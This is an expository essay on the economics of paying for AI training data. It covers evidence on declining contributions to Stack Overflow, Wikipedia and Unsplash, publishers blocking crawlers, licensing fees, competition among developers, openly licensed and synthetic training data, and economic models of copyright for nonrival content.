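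Two studies from 2024 tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Burtch, Lee and Chen found that Stack Overflow's biggest declines were on topics ChatGPT handled well, but they found no decline in Reddit's programming communities. They thought Reddit's social side might keep people there.

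These studies can't show whether the missing questions mattered. If a thousand beginners stop asking how to reverse a list in Python, nobody loses much, because Stack Overflow answered that years ago. Burtch and colleagues found that newer users accounted for most of the decline, which is consistent with most of the lost questions being of this kind. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among experienced users and no clear change in the votes that posts received, so the site seems to have lost more than duplicates and its worst questions.

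Votes are a rough measure of value. A question about an obscure bug may get two votes because only two people have the bug, even if the thread is the only public record of how to fix it. Both studies also describe the effects of the first version of ChatGPT. Today's coding agents, which can find and fix many bugs themselves, probably replace a different set of questions.

The evidence on Wikipedia's editors is more limited. Lyu and colleagues found in 2025 that after ChatGPT's release, popular, recently created articles lost more readers if they resembled what ChatGPT would write. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, who summarise the study, describe its evidence of reduced editing as weaker, and their own study didn't measure editing.

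Reddit seems to have gained from Google's AI summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that Reddit communities got more comments, from more people, after exposure to the summaries. Reddit doesn't usually appear near the top of ordinary search results, but the summaries cite it often. Wikipedia already ranked near the top, so it had more visits to lose.

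Reddit's users get none of its licence income, so payment can't explain the extra comments. Presumably more people found the conversations and joined in, which suggests that contributors on such sites respond to an audience.

Zhao and Berman studied both hiring and output at news publishers. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writers, editors and similar staff fell more slowly than advertisements for other jobs at the same publishers. This counts against the idea that publishers quickly replaced journalists with AI. But job advertisements don't measure employment, and the study's main period ends in May 2024, before visits from search fell and before Business Insider's layoffs.

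Zhao and Berman measured output by counting pieces of code in web pages and comparing the news sites with 100 large retailers. Relative to the retailers, the code that marks articles and sections fell by about 31%, though that result is only weakly significant after correcting for the number of tests. Buttons, forms and other interactive elements rose by 68%, and advertising technology by 50%. The number of new article pages fell slightly, while the number of images rose sharply.

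Zhao and Berman think that publishers are moving towards material that language models can't easily copy. That may be true of the pictures and interactive features, but the growth in advertising code looks more like an attempt to earn more from each remaining visitor. Counts of code are also a poor measure of journalism, since a redesign can remove a tag from every page without changing the text. The study doesn't measure how many original stories the publishers broke.

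### Creators who object to training

The clearest evidence about training itself comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers give away pictures. In summer 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 of its roughly six million images as a dataset for AI training. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), by Christian Peukert and four co-authors, compares photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with those whose pictures were not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release.

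Afterwards, the photographers in the dataset uploaded about 40% fewer new pictures than the others, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the business school where one of the co-authors works. They were also more likely to leave Unsplash. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, and people with more pictures in the dataset reacted more strongly than those with fewer. Photographers who also posted on Instagram didn't start posting more there, so they don't seem to have just moved their work to another site.

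This is a strong result because readers going elsewhere can't easily explain it. Both groups were on the same site and had the same audience, but only one group's pictures were in the dataset. The gap grew after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Both groups faced competition from image generators by then, but the people whose pictures were in the dataset may have become more aware of what they had helped to build.

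It is harder to say what these photographers objected to, because nobody asked them. They had already agreed to let strangers use their work for free, so they can't have objected to unpaid use in general. Some may have objected to a company profiting from their work, and others may not have wanted it used for training even for a fee.

Photographers in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, the site's paid service, which also forbids AI training on its images. This doesn't show whether they joined for the money or for the ban. A price for training data might have kept them uploading if they wanted the money, but not if they wanted the ban.

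The effect on the whole collection was also small. Esade reports that over three years the release reduced the variety of new images by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%. Most photographers kept posting, and there was no shortage of pictures. The same reaction could do much more harm to a site that depends on a few specialists. But people who post pictures for anyone to use may not react like novelists or reporters, so the 40% can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of work.

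Publishers who object to training more often respond by blocking crawlers, and some seem to have lost visitors as a result. About three quarters of the 30 news sites Zhao and Berman studied blocked OpenAI's crawlers at some point from mid-2023. They did so at different times, so Zhao and Berman could compare each blocking site with sites that hadn't yet blocked AI crawlers or never did. They used three separate sources of data on weekly visits and repeated the analysis with a method that gives more weight to the comparison sites whose earlier traffic best matches that of the blocking sites.

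| Source of data | Change within six weeks | Confidence interval | Change under the other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% | −8.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% | −7.1% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% | −1.8% |

Comscore's figures matter most because they come from a panel of American households and so exclude bots. If a site's visit count includes bots, blocking them will lower it. The fall in the Comscore data could easily be due to chance, and it nearly disappears under the other method.

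Zhao and Berman suggest that when a publisher blocks AI crawlers, chatbots mention it less often, so fewer people think of visiting it. This is possible but doesn't seem very likely for 2023. Blocking a crawler doesn't remove what a model has already learned, and chatbots were sending publishers very few visitors at the time. It is hard to see how losing a few mentions could reduce traffic to a site like CNN by a fifteenth in six weeks.

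The comparison is also weak because 24 of the 30 sites eventually blocked the crawlers, so only six never did. The loss was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and the study found none among publishers ranked from 101st to 500th. However, traffic trends before the block look normal, and testing random fake blocking dates didn't produce similar falls. Blocking may therefore have reduced large publishers' traffic for a few months. It didn't bring visitors back, which some publishers had hoped it would.

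Blocking also reduces what AI developers can collect without reducing what journalists write. Subscribers can still read an article behind a paywall. *When Search Eats the Web* models how this could still damage the open web. In that model, visits fund new content, and the best publishers leave the open web first because they have other ways to earn money. The remaining open pages are then worse on average, even if nobody has stopped writing.

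### More content, made more cheaply

The number of online articles has probably grown. Live in the Future cites an analysis by the marketing firm Graphite of 65,000 web articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. Detection software labelled fewer than 10% of the articles published before 2023 as AI-written, compared with more than 40% of those from 2024 and 52% of those from May 2025.

If people kept writing as many articles as before, a 52% machine-written share would mean the total had slightly more than doubled. But the share would also rise if people wrote less, so it can't show whether they kept writing as much. Detection software also makes mistakes, and it may classify an article as machine-written when a person drafted it and a chatbot polished it.

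AI's share of published articles is also different from its share of what people read. Graphite has reported separately that people wrote about 86% of the articles that rank in Google's results, which suggests that most AI-written pages get almost no readers.

This evidence reveals little about quality. An AI-written page can be accurate and useful, but it adds to the supply of knowledge only if it contains information that wasn't already available. The large newspapers in Zhao and Berman's study didn't start publishing more text, so the growth seems to have come mostly from elsewhere.

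A payment pool that paid the same for every token would pay for AI-generated pages as well, unless somebody could reliably tell them apart from human work. Because these pages are cheap to produce, it would also give people a reason to make more of them.

### The paradox of reuse

Wikipedia's supporters were worrying about lost visits years before ChatGPT. Around 2015, Google began to answer searches in a box that sometimes reused Wikipedia's text without naming it. Nick Vincent, a computer scientist who studies the relationship between AI and its data, calls the resulting problem the paradox of reuse. A company's reuse of a commons, meaning a resource that a community maintains and shares, weakens the contributions that sustain it:

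1. Volunteers write articles that anyone may reuse.
2. A search engine or chatbot uses them to answer questions.
3. Fewer people visit the site, so fewer become editors or donors.
4. The articles get worse, or nobody updates them.
5. The answers that depend on them eventually get worse too.

The evidence gets weaker further down this list. AI answers clearly replace visits. Fewer visits plausibly lead to fewer contributions, and an older case supports this. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia on the mainland. Zhang and Zhu reported in 2011 that contributors to the Chinese edition who lived elsewhere, and could still edit it, then contributed about 43% less on average. These contributors seem to have lost interest after losing so many readers.

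The block was a far bigger shock than anything AI has done to Wikipedia so far, because it removed most of the potential audience and many fellow editors at once. Losing 5% of search visits might have a small effect of the same kind, or no measurable effect.

The last step hasn't happened. AI models have become much better at programming even though Stack Overflow has lost most of its new questions. Vincent and Pham take this objection seriously and worry that people will conclude that online communities never mattered to AI, or stopped mattering around 2022.

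They answer that people still produce the knowledge, but it now goes to AI companies instead of public websites. A programmer who fixed an unusual bug in 2019 might have posted the solution on Stack Overflow, where anyone could read or copy it. Today she might fix it with a coding agent. A record of the problem and the fix is then stored on the AI company's servers, and the company may train its next model on it unless she has opted out. If it does, the next programmer with that bug can benefit from her work through the model, without either of them knowing.

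Economists call a good that is nonrival but excludable a club good. Vincent and Pham argue that AI products are club goods that still feel like public goods, because companies sell them cheaply and offer free versions. They call this a "quasi-enclosure", since a company could raise its prices sharply or stop serving the public at any time. Stack Overflow's owner could not cut off access to the answers it had already released, because other people had copies.

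This explains the progress of AI better than the original paradox does. If coding agents supply their owners with plenty of new data, the AI companies may not need the commons, and everyone else has more reason to worry about losing it. But Vincent and Pham offer little evidence that these records are as good as what they replace. On Stack Overflow, other programmers could point out that an answer was wrong or out of date. A private record shows that the code ran, but code that runs can still be wrong. Vincent and Pham also suggest that people are putting more effort into knowledge work overall, but they base this on impression rather than measurement.

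Paying for training data would do little to reverse the decline of a site like Stack Overflow. Its users left because chatbots answer in seconds and don't reject questions as duplicates. Paying the company that owns the site wouldn't bring them back, and paying each user a few cents for a question probably wouldn't either. Credit and visible links might do more for Wikipedia, because they could bring in new editors. Vincent and Pham note that attribution was a fairly simple fix when the problem was Google's answer boxes. But the experiment on AI summaries is discouraging, since so few people click on the links inside them.

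### Whether licence income pays for new work

None of the studies described here measures new content that exists because of licence income. Zhao and Berman mention licensing as a subject for future research. A good study would follow publishers that signed licensing contracts and similar publishers that didn't, and count how much original work each produced before and after the contracts began.

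A fair comparison would be hard to find. AI companies tend to sign the largest publisher in each country, which differs from smaller publishers in many ways besides its contract. Publishers also pool the fee with their other income, so even they may not know which reporter it paid for.

Advertising rates can help show whether the payments are large enough to replace revenue from lost visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a typical site earns $8.99 to $30.81 from advertising per thousand page views. Meta reportedly pays News Corp up to $50 million a year, which at those rates equals the advertising revenue from 1.6 to 5.6 billion page views.

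Four of News Corp's sites, including *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, had about 4.7 billion visits in 2023, according to the SimilarWeb figures in Zhao and Berman. If people viewed one page per visit, this contract could replace the advertising revenue from at least a third of those visits. People often view more than one page, so the true share is probably lower, but the contract still pays a lot compared with the losses that the studies find.

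For the small site about moths, a $17 share of a $10 billion budget would equal the advertising revenue from between 550 and 1,900 page views. That might be generous if the site has few readers, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone to spend a weekend taking new photographs for it.

Visits also bring publishers more than advertising revenue. Agarwal and Sen point out that licence payments don't replace the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber, learn what readers want, or build a reputation. Vincent notes that a publisher can sign a contract and still lose more from the fall in traffic than it gains from the fee. The contract may even reduce traffic further if it lets the AI product give fuller answers from the publisher's articles.

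A publisher that licenses its work to an AI company doesn't have to spend the money on reporting. It receives the fee for an old archive whether or not it hires another journalist. A contract for new articles gives it more reason to keep producing them, especially if the buyer can decline to renew. But that incentive is weaker for articles the buyer values less, and a buyer may want national political coverage but have little interest in reports on local council decisions.

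## What paid training data would do to AI developers and their users

Licence fees are income for owners and a cost for AI developers. How much they would harm competition depends on what kind of payment owners or lawmakers choose. Suppose one developer earns $20 billion a year, another earns $200 million, and both want the same collection of text:

| Form of payment | Developer earning $20 billion | Developer earning $200 million |
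|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $200 million a year | 1% of revenue | All of its revenue |
| Royalty of 1% of revenue | $200 million | $2 million |
| Exclusive contract for the larger firm at $200 million a year | 1% of revenue | No access at any price |

A price per token works much like a flat fee, because a start-up needs about as much text as Google to train a similar model. A royalty on revenue takes the same share from both firms, and a start-up with no sales yet pays nothing. But a royalty is hard to apply evenly, because Google can add AI to its search engine without charging for it, and someone would then have to decide how much of Google's revenue came from AI.

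Owners can charge different developers different fees. One developer's use of a text doesn't stop another from using it, so a publisher that has sold its archive to OpenAI for $50 million could also sell it to a start-up for $50,000. The publisher would gain from the second sale unless OpenAI then demanded a discount. But legal fees could easily exceed $50,000, so small deals are only practical on standard terms.

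### The claim that only the largest developers could pay

Besides its legal argument for fair use, the US Department of Justice argues that requiring licences would reduce competition. It says that only the largest technology companies "might have the capital necessary" for licences, and that they would end up with an oligopoly on training. The fees would subsidise old media companies, which have published the most text. The department takes no position on whether licensing would be financially feasible, so its argument doesn't depend on any estimate of the fees.

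Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, makes a similar case. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, argues that start-ups can't afford to negotiate separately with powerful publishers and have no large private collections of data to use instead. He expects users to pay more for worse products because fewer start-ups would be able to compete.

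The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank in London, also complains that licensing consists of deals between large platforms and a handful of AI labs. But the losers it names are personal blogs, niche forums and small academic journals, which would be selling data, not buying it. Its argument supports the claim that licensing favours big companies, but does not show that small developers would disappear.

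The department's point about old media is doubtful too. When researchers removed the pages of 1,158 news publishers from a large collection of educational web pages, the collection shrank by only about 4%. Sites that had opted out of AI crawling, many of them news sites, had made up another 8%. So if every token earned the same, news publishers would probably get a modest share of the money. Existing contracts do favour large publishers, but that is because buyers choose those publishers.

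The filing may also represent the views of less of the government than its title suggests. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that it surprised key agencies. Fischer (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that lawmakers have since asked whether outside companies influenced it. Neither report shows that the filing's argument is wrong.

A better test is to compare the fees with the other costs of entering the market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that training a leading model cost about $100 million and that models then in development would cost about $1 billion. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), he projected $5–10 billion for 2025–26. A $200 million fee would add 2–4% to that cost, and a developer that can raise $5 billion for computing can probably raise another $200 million.

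The same fee would be forty times the budget of a developer that spends $5 million on a small specialised model. So the department's argument seems weakest for the companies trying to catch up with OpenAI, and much stronger for the thousands of smaller developers that would never have competed with it.

### Exclusive deals and the advantages of free copying

Exclusive contracts seem to be uncommon so far. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, reviewed public information about the deals and found exclusivity "extraordinarily rare". She worries more about arrangements with a similar effect. After its deal with Google, for instance, Reddit blocked other search engines, so for a time only Google could show new Reddit posts. Some publishers also take part of their payment as credits for an AI company's products, which makes it harder to switch to a rival later.

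Radsch argues that free copying also favours large firms. While the law is unclear, a rich company can copy first and fight the lawsuits later. Microsoft and Google promise to cover copyright claims against their business customers, which few start-ups could afford. Schneier on Security's *As the AI Arms Race Ramps up* suggests that companies with enough money treat settlements like Anthropic's $1.5 billion as a cost of doing business.

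These are good reasons to want a clear rule, but the rule wouldn't have to require payment. If the courts decided that all training was fair use, start-ups wouldn't need a fund for lawsuits or have to pay fees.

Large companies would have another advantage even if copying from the open web stayed free, because much of the best data isn't there. Meta trains on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Google trains on YouTube videos, and has told other companies that doing the same would violate YouTube's terms. Requiring licences for the rest of the web would increase this advantage, since Google would still have YouTube while a start-up would have to buy all its data.

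A duty to pay could also favour established firms if it covered only future copying. They would keep models already trained on free text, while newcomers would have to pay for the same pages. A royalty on current revenue would avoid this, because it would also apply to sales of the older models.

Peukert, writing in the competition journal ProMarket, accepts that separate contracts would concentrate the market. He instead proposes a compulsory licence, open to any qualified developer on the same terms. This would remove most of the negotiating costs and prevent exclusive deals.

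Peukert wants larger firms to pay more, partly because they use more data. But a small firm may need just as much data to build a competing model, so the fee would have to depend on revenue to protect small developers. The intermediary that Farboodi and colleagues proposed would put small developers at a disadvantage, because it would charge a high fixed fee for access and little for additional data.

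### Models trained on openly licensed text

Developers that can't afford licences could use text that is free to copy. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of it from 30 sources, including government documents, old books, Wikipedia, research papers and open-source code. They trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens of this text and compared it with models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

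Comma averaged 57.4 on eleven standard tests, compared with 55.8 for Meta's Llama 2 and 58.8 for DeepSeekLLM, according to the scores published with *Comma v0.1-2T*. But Comma did far better than Llama 2 on the two programming tests. Without them, Comma averages 60.6 and Llama 2 62.1.

Its worst result against Llama 2 was on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, where it scored 64.4 to Llama 2's 76.2. Kandpal and colleagues point out that this test depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, which openly licensed collections mostly lack. The small site about moths is one example. No single site like it matters much, but a model trained on very few of them seems to do worse on questions about ordinary life.

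The other problem is quantity. To train Comma on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on 36 trillion tokens and beat Comma on most tests. It's impossible to tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the licences and how much to Qwen3 having 18 times as much training.

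Openly licensed text is even scarcer in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, less than a tenth of what Comma trained on. A licence requirement with no affordable way to pay could therefore do more harm to developers of German models than to developers of English ones.

A newer collection performs closer to the unlicensed ones. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) combined openly licensed text, government pages and machine-written exercises. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from each of several collections. Their collection beat the other openly licensed ones by a wide margin and overtook FineWeb-Edu, a popular set of unlicensed educational pages, but it still trailed the best unlicensed collections.

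Developers could also keep using the open web but exclude every site that opts out. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested this with models of 1.5 billion parameters. A model trained with those sites averaged 42.5 on ten general tests, and one trained without them averaged 42.8. With all 1,158 news publishers removed as well, the average was 42.6. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

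This result weakens news publishers' bargaining position, but it doesn't mean that news has no value. Copies of many articles survived on other sites, and general tests don't cover things like last night's council decision. In medicine, by contrast, adding the missing pages late in a long training run raised a model's score from 61.4 to 63.0 on one set of medical questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on another set about health and science.

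All these models are tiny by current standards, and Fan and colleagues say they don't know whether larger ones would show the same pattern. Their study removed only sites that had opted out and the news publishers. If every owner had to give permission, most of the text the study used would be unavailable.

### How far machine-written text can replace human text

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written. The IEA thinks it is a poor substitute and says language models "seem to only be trainable on human-produced content". It cites a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models lose information when they train on other models' output.

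*MixtureVitae* contradicts the general claim that training on machine-written text makes models worse. Its models did especially well in mathematics and programming, which Nguyen and colleagues credit to the exercises and worked reasoning they had added, much of it machine-written. Training on human text plus a million good exercises can improve a model, even if training on its own unfiltered output may well make it worse.

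Synthetic data should work best where software can check the answer. A developer can generate ten solutions to a programming problem, run them all, and keep the ones that work. News can't be generated this way, so synthetic data limits what textbook publishers can charge AI developers much more than it limits what local newspapers can charge.

Synthetic data also depends on human writing more than it appears to. Radsch points out that good synthetic data requires a good model, which is itself trained on large amounts of real text. If that text was unlicensed, developers who train on the machine-written exercises may get some of its value without paying its owners. Nguyen and colleagues used only models whose licences allow this use, but those licences don't establish who owned the text the models learned from. Kandpal and colleagues left out machine-written text for this reason.

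### Researchers, open models and other countries

An open-weight developer publishes a model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. A fee for each use would be almost impossible to collect, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies. A royalty on the developer's revenue would cost the developer little, but it wouldn't cover the money that other companies make from the model. A flat fee could stop a university from publishing a model at all.

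Legal doubt already limits what small developers release. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes how a lone researcher trained an existing open model further on research articles. Because 1,226 of the articles had restrictive or missing licences, the researcher did not release the model trained on all of them, and instead released one trained further on only the permissively licensed articles. Both started from a Qwen3 model, whose developer had a larger budget and had trained it on trillions of tokens.

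Openness also makes a developer easier to sue. A company that keeps its training data secret gives owners little evidence, while researchers who publish theirs may have to take it down, as happened with the Pile. *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss model, went further than most to avoid this. Its developers checked sites' robots.txt files as of January 2025 and deleted pages from sites that objected by then, even if those sites had allowed crawling when the pages were copied.

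Exempting non-commercial research would help people like these, and the European Union already has such an exemption for text and data mining. Lawmakers would need to stop companies from paying a university to train a model and then using the model themselves. Perault suggests that governments also release more of their own data, such as NASA's, through a public commons. That would help small developers without charging anyone else, though Google could use the data too.

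Large developers could avoid a national licence requirement by training in another country. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the government knows of no leading general-purpose model trained in British data centres, and it considers British copyright law a significant constraint. The Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies' economic modelling defective* (2026) argues that shortages of skills, computing power, energy and land matter more. The agency has an interest in that conclusion because it collects fees for rights holders, but cheap electricity surely influences where companies build data centres.

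A country can close this gap by applying its rule to any model sold there. The European Union drafted Recital 106 of its AI Act to stop developers from gaining an advantage through weaker copyright rules abroad (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). Such a rule would protect European developers from being undercut at home, but not in other markets.

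### What users would pay

The licence fees known so far are very small per user. The six news contracts with known annual sums come to about $160 million a year. Reddit's "other revenue", which includes data licensing, adds about $190 million a year at its latest quarterly rate. The total is about $350 million a year, or 14 cents for each of the 2.5 billion people who regularly use generative AI. One training run at the low end of Amodei's projection would cost 14 times that annual total.

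Many contracts are secret, so the real total is higher. If it were ten times as high, it would be only $1.40 per person. Even Matthew Prince's $10 billion pool, at $4 per person, would cost as much each year as one or two of those training runs. Users would notice the cost only if companies passed it on unevenly, for example by making paying subscribers cover the share of everyone who uses the free version.

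How much of the cost companies pass on to users also depends on the form of payment. A flat fee doesn't make the next answer more expensive to produce, so a developer has little reason to raise its price right away. Users would lose later if the fee drove out competitors. A royalty adds to the cost of every sale. With a 5% royalty, a $20 subscription would rise by about a dollar if the company passed on the full amount. A royalty is therefore better for start-ups than a flat fee, but it would probably raise prices for users sooner.

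The larger risk for users may be losing access to a product. The UK government considered requiring a licence for every model sold in Britain, wherever the developer had trained it. It warned that some foreign developers might delay releasing their best models there or leave the market. A company is more likely to do that in Britain than in the United States or the whole European Union, where it would lose many more customers. The government's assessment does not estimate the loss to users, but a British business that went a year without the best model could easily lose more than $4 per employee.

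## Whether knowledge that costs nothing to share should have a price

Once an article exists, another copy costs almost nothing to make, so charging even an affordable price may shut out a user without saving anyone money. But if everyone expects to pay nothing, a publisher may decide not to pay a reporter to write the article.

### One article and three buyers

Suppose an article costs $60 to write. A large developer values it at $50, a mid-sized one at $30 and a small one at $10. The publisher has to charge them all the same price:

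| Price | Who buys | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Large developer | $50 |
| $30 | Large and mid-sized developers | $60 |
| $10 | All three | $30 |

Suppose an article costs $60 to produce and is worth $80 in total to two AI developers and $10 to a third, smaller one. If sales have to cover the cost, the best price is $30. The two larger developers buy the article, and the net gain is $20. The small developer goes without, although giving it a copy would have cost nothing. If taxpayers paid the $60 and the article were free, it would be worth $90 to the three developers, and the net gain would be $30.

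Suppose the article costs $70 to produce. No single price brings in more than $60, so a publisher that depends on these buyers won't commission it, even though it would be worth $90 to them in total.

The publisher could avoid the problem by charging each developer exactly what the article is worth to that developer. That would bring in $90 and exclude nobody. But the publisher doesn't know these values, and the large developer has an incentive to claim that the article is worth only $10.

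In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson described when a society should pay for a good that everyone can use at once. A loaf of bread is worth making if its buyer values it at more than it costs to make. Everyone can use the same article, so it is worth producing if its value to all of them combined exceeds the cost of producing it once. The same test applies to improvements. If $8 of extra fact-checking would make the article worth $5, $3 and $1 more to the three developers, it is worth doing, because the total gain is $9. But the publisher could raise its price only from $30 to $33, which would bring in just $6 more from two buyers, so it wouldn't pay for the fact-checking.

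The example leaves out human readers. If subscribers and advertisers already cover the $60, the article will exist whatever developers pay, and charging developers only keeps some of them out. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), a volume by ten economists for the U.S. Copyright Office, calls training "incremental" if it doesn't affect a copyright owner's other income and "substitutional" if it replaces that income. The economists expect most cases to fall in between. They compare this with online piracy, where each illegal copy displaced less than one legal sale on average.

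They also point out that training without payment can do harm even when owners lose no sales, because an owner who can charge developers only by putting up a paywall will shut out human readers too. They suggest that requiring developers to buy licences may be the only workable remedy. Charging developers could keep pages free for everyone else. This is a good argument for a price, but it assumes that owners would take their paywalls down again.

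### Who should own data that many can use

Owners sometimes refuse to sell at any price. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) studies this problem for data such as medical images and recordings from driverless cars. Suppose several hospitals train software to recognise skin cancer. If they share their patients' images, each hospital's program learns from all of them instead of a small sample, and no hospital has fewer images than before.

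A company that owns such data may still keep it from others, because a competitor could use it to put the company out of business. Consumers don't have this worry. If they own the data about themselves, they can sell it to many companies and hold some back for privacy. A numerical example compares the results:

| Rule | Share of data that other companies can use | Welfare compared with the ideal |
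|---|---|---|
| Ideal arrangement | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 99.5% |
| Companies own the data | 13% | 92.5% |
| Nobody may sell data | 0% | 39.6% |

Even the ideal arrangement stops at 56% because people value their privacy. Jones and Tonetti warn that the example doesn't measure the real economy. They assume, for instance, that every company's data is equally useful to every other company, which probably makes a ban on sales look worse than it would be.

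The argument supports selling published work to many developers rather than signing exclusive contracts. It also gives a reason to worry about owners that compete with the buyer, such as Thomson Reuters, which refused to license its headnotes to Ross. A newspaper that doesn't build AI has less to fear from a developer, unless the developer's chatbot takes its readers.

But the data in Jones and Tonetti's model are a by-product. Driving a mile creates a record of that mile, and nobody needs extra pay to produce it. An investigation into a corrupt minister isn't a by-product, so the model can't show whether reporters need the money. Reddit posts fit the model better, since people write them for their own reasons. By the same logic, the right to sell the posts should perhaps belong to Reddit's users instead of Reddit.

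The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. The concern is fair, because any number of companies can use the same file, but only one can profit from having exclusive access to it.

### Payment after the harm is known

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) studies work that somebody has to invest in. He assumes that developers use too many works to negotiate with the owners beforehand. If that is right, developers won't use works whose owners have a right to refuse, so no price is set.

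The model goes like this:

1. Many creators decide how good to make their work, and one AI company decides how good to make its model. Good work makes training cheaper.
2. Some of the work leaks, meaning that people who use the model can sometimes get the content without buying it. Nobody knows in advance whose work will leak most.
3. The company releases the model, and everyone finds out how much each work leaks.
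4. The creators and the company set their prices, and consumers decide what to buy.

Under full copyright, the company trains on nothing. Creators lose no sales, but the model is worse. Without copyright, the company trains on everything, and creators put in less effort because they expect to earn less. Gans (2024), a draft of the same paper, uses simple cost formulas to work out when having no copyright is better:

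γ > r² / (2 × (1 − r))

Here r is the average leakage, from 0 to 1, and γ is how much good content reduces the cost of training. For free training to be better, γ has to exceed only 0.025 if r is 0.2, but 1.6 if r is 0.8. So free training is better when works are useful to developers and rarely leak. Gans thinks this explains why economics teachers don't owe royalties on the textbooks they learned from, since their lessons do publishers little harm on average.

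He then adds a third rule. The company may train on everything, but once the leakage is known, owners whose losses exceed a threshold can claim their lost profits. With r at 0.5, γ at 1 and a threshold of zero, the formulas give:

| Rule | Quality of creators' work | Quality of the AI model | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copyright | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| No copyright | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.61 |
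| Payment after the fact | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.70 |

Creators put in as much effort as they would under full copyright because the company compensates them for their losses, and the company can still train on all their work. A lower threshold is better as long as the company can afford the damages.

The exact figures deserve caution because, in these formulas, an AI model trained on none of the creators' work is already worth eight times as much as all that work, so a small improvement in the model can outweigh a large loss to creators. The rule also pays creators for harm rather than for what their work contributes to the model. Even with full compensation, the quality of their work in the formulas is 0.25, less than half the ideal.

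American law contains some parts of this rule. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the question of market effect remains open. Judge Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey* comes closest to Gans's idea, since it accepted that authors with better evidence of harm might win.

The *Bartz* settlement also came after the fact, but it paid the same amount for every book, whether or not Claude had reduced the author's sales. Under Gans's rule, owners would have to show their own losses. A newspaper whose articles a chatbot repeats might be able to do that, but a novelist who loses readers to machine-written thrillers probably couldn't, because of the same causation problem that weakens the market dilution theory.

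### Whether bargaining is really impossible

Gans applies his assumption only to large models trained on a huge number of works. He accepts that owners may be able to negotiate when a developer uses identifiable material, as in retrieval. He reports that copyright can be desirable in such cases.

The licences signed so far show that this exception is large. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in mid-2023. Lutes reports that the developer of Stable Audio licensed more than 800,000 audio files from a single library. Some kinds of model can be trained entirely on licensed and free material. *Dream machine* (2026) lists Adobe's image generator Firefly, which was trained on licensed stock pictures, openly licensed material and works whose copyright has expired. It also lists an image generator trained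 only on Getty's library and Moonvalley's video model Marey, trained on licensed video.

In most of these examples, though, one company controlled a large collection, and Adobe and Getty already had their own libraries. Lutes adds that developers tend to buy licences for material they can't easily scrape. This evidence doesn't show that a developer could negotiate with the owners of millions of small websites. Gans's assumption looks wrong for stock pictures, recorded music and large news archives, but right for most of the open web.

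The economists in Lutes argue that a missing market isn't always a failure. If a page about moths is worth five cents to a developer and a contract would cost $50 to arrange, the two sides are right not to sign one. But because the page is nonrival, meaning one person's use doesn't leave less for others, the developer doesn't have to go without it. If training on the page costs its owner nothing, free use is better than a contract or no use.

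This suggests different rules for different material. Owners of large collections could keep the right to refuse, because refusal can lead to a negotiation. Developers could use scattered pages without permission but have to pay for any serious harm they cause. The owner of the moth site would then have a weaker right than Reddit, but a right to refuse would be of little use to that owner if no developer would negotiate anyway.

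The volume is cautious about compulsory licences, partly because owners can reduce the cost of negotiating by selling their works together voluntarily.

### When developers run out of old material

*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) examines how the best rule changes over time. In the first of two periods, the most skilled creators work by hand, less skilled ones use an AI tool, and the least skilled produce nothing. The AI company can then use human work to build a better model for the second period.

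If the company already has plenty of old material, letting it train for free is best, because paying creators would make improvement more expensive without giving the company anything it lacked. If the old material has run out, the company needs new human work, and free training can backfire. When the first model is good enough, every creator uses it, so nobody produces new human work and the model can't improve.

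A very high price leads to the same result. The company buys nothing, so creators earn nothing from training and have no extra reason to work by hand. In Yang and Zhang's simulations, a moderate payment did best.

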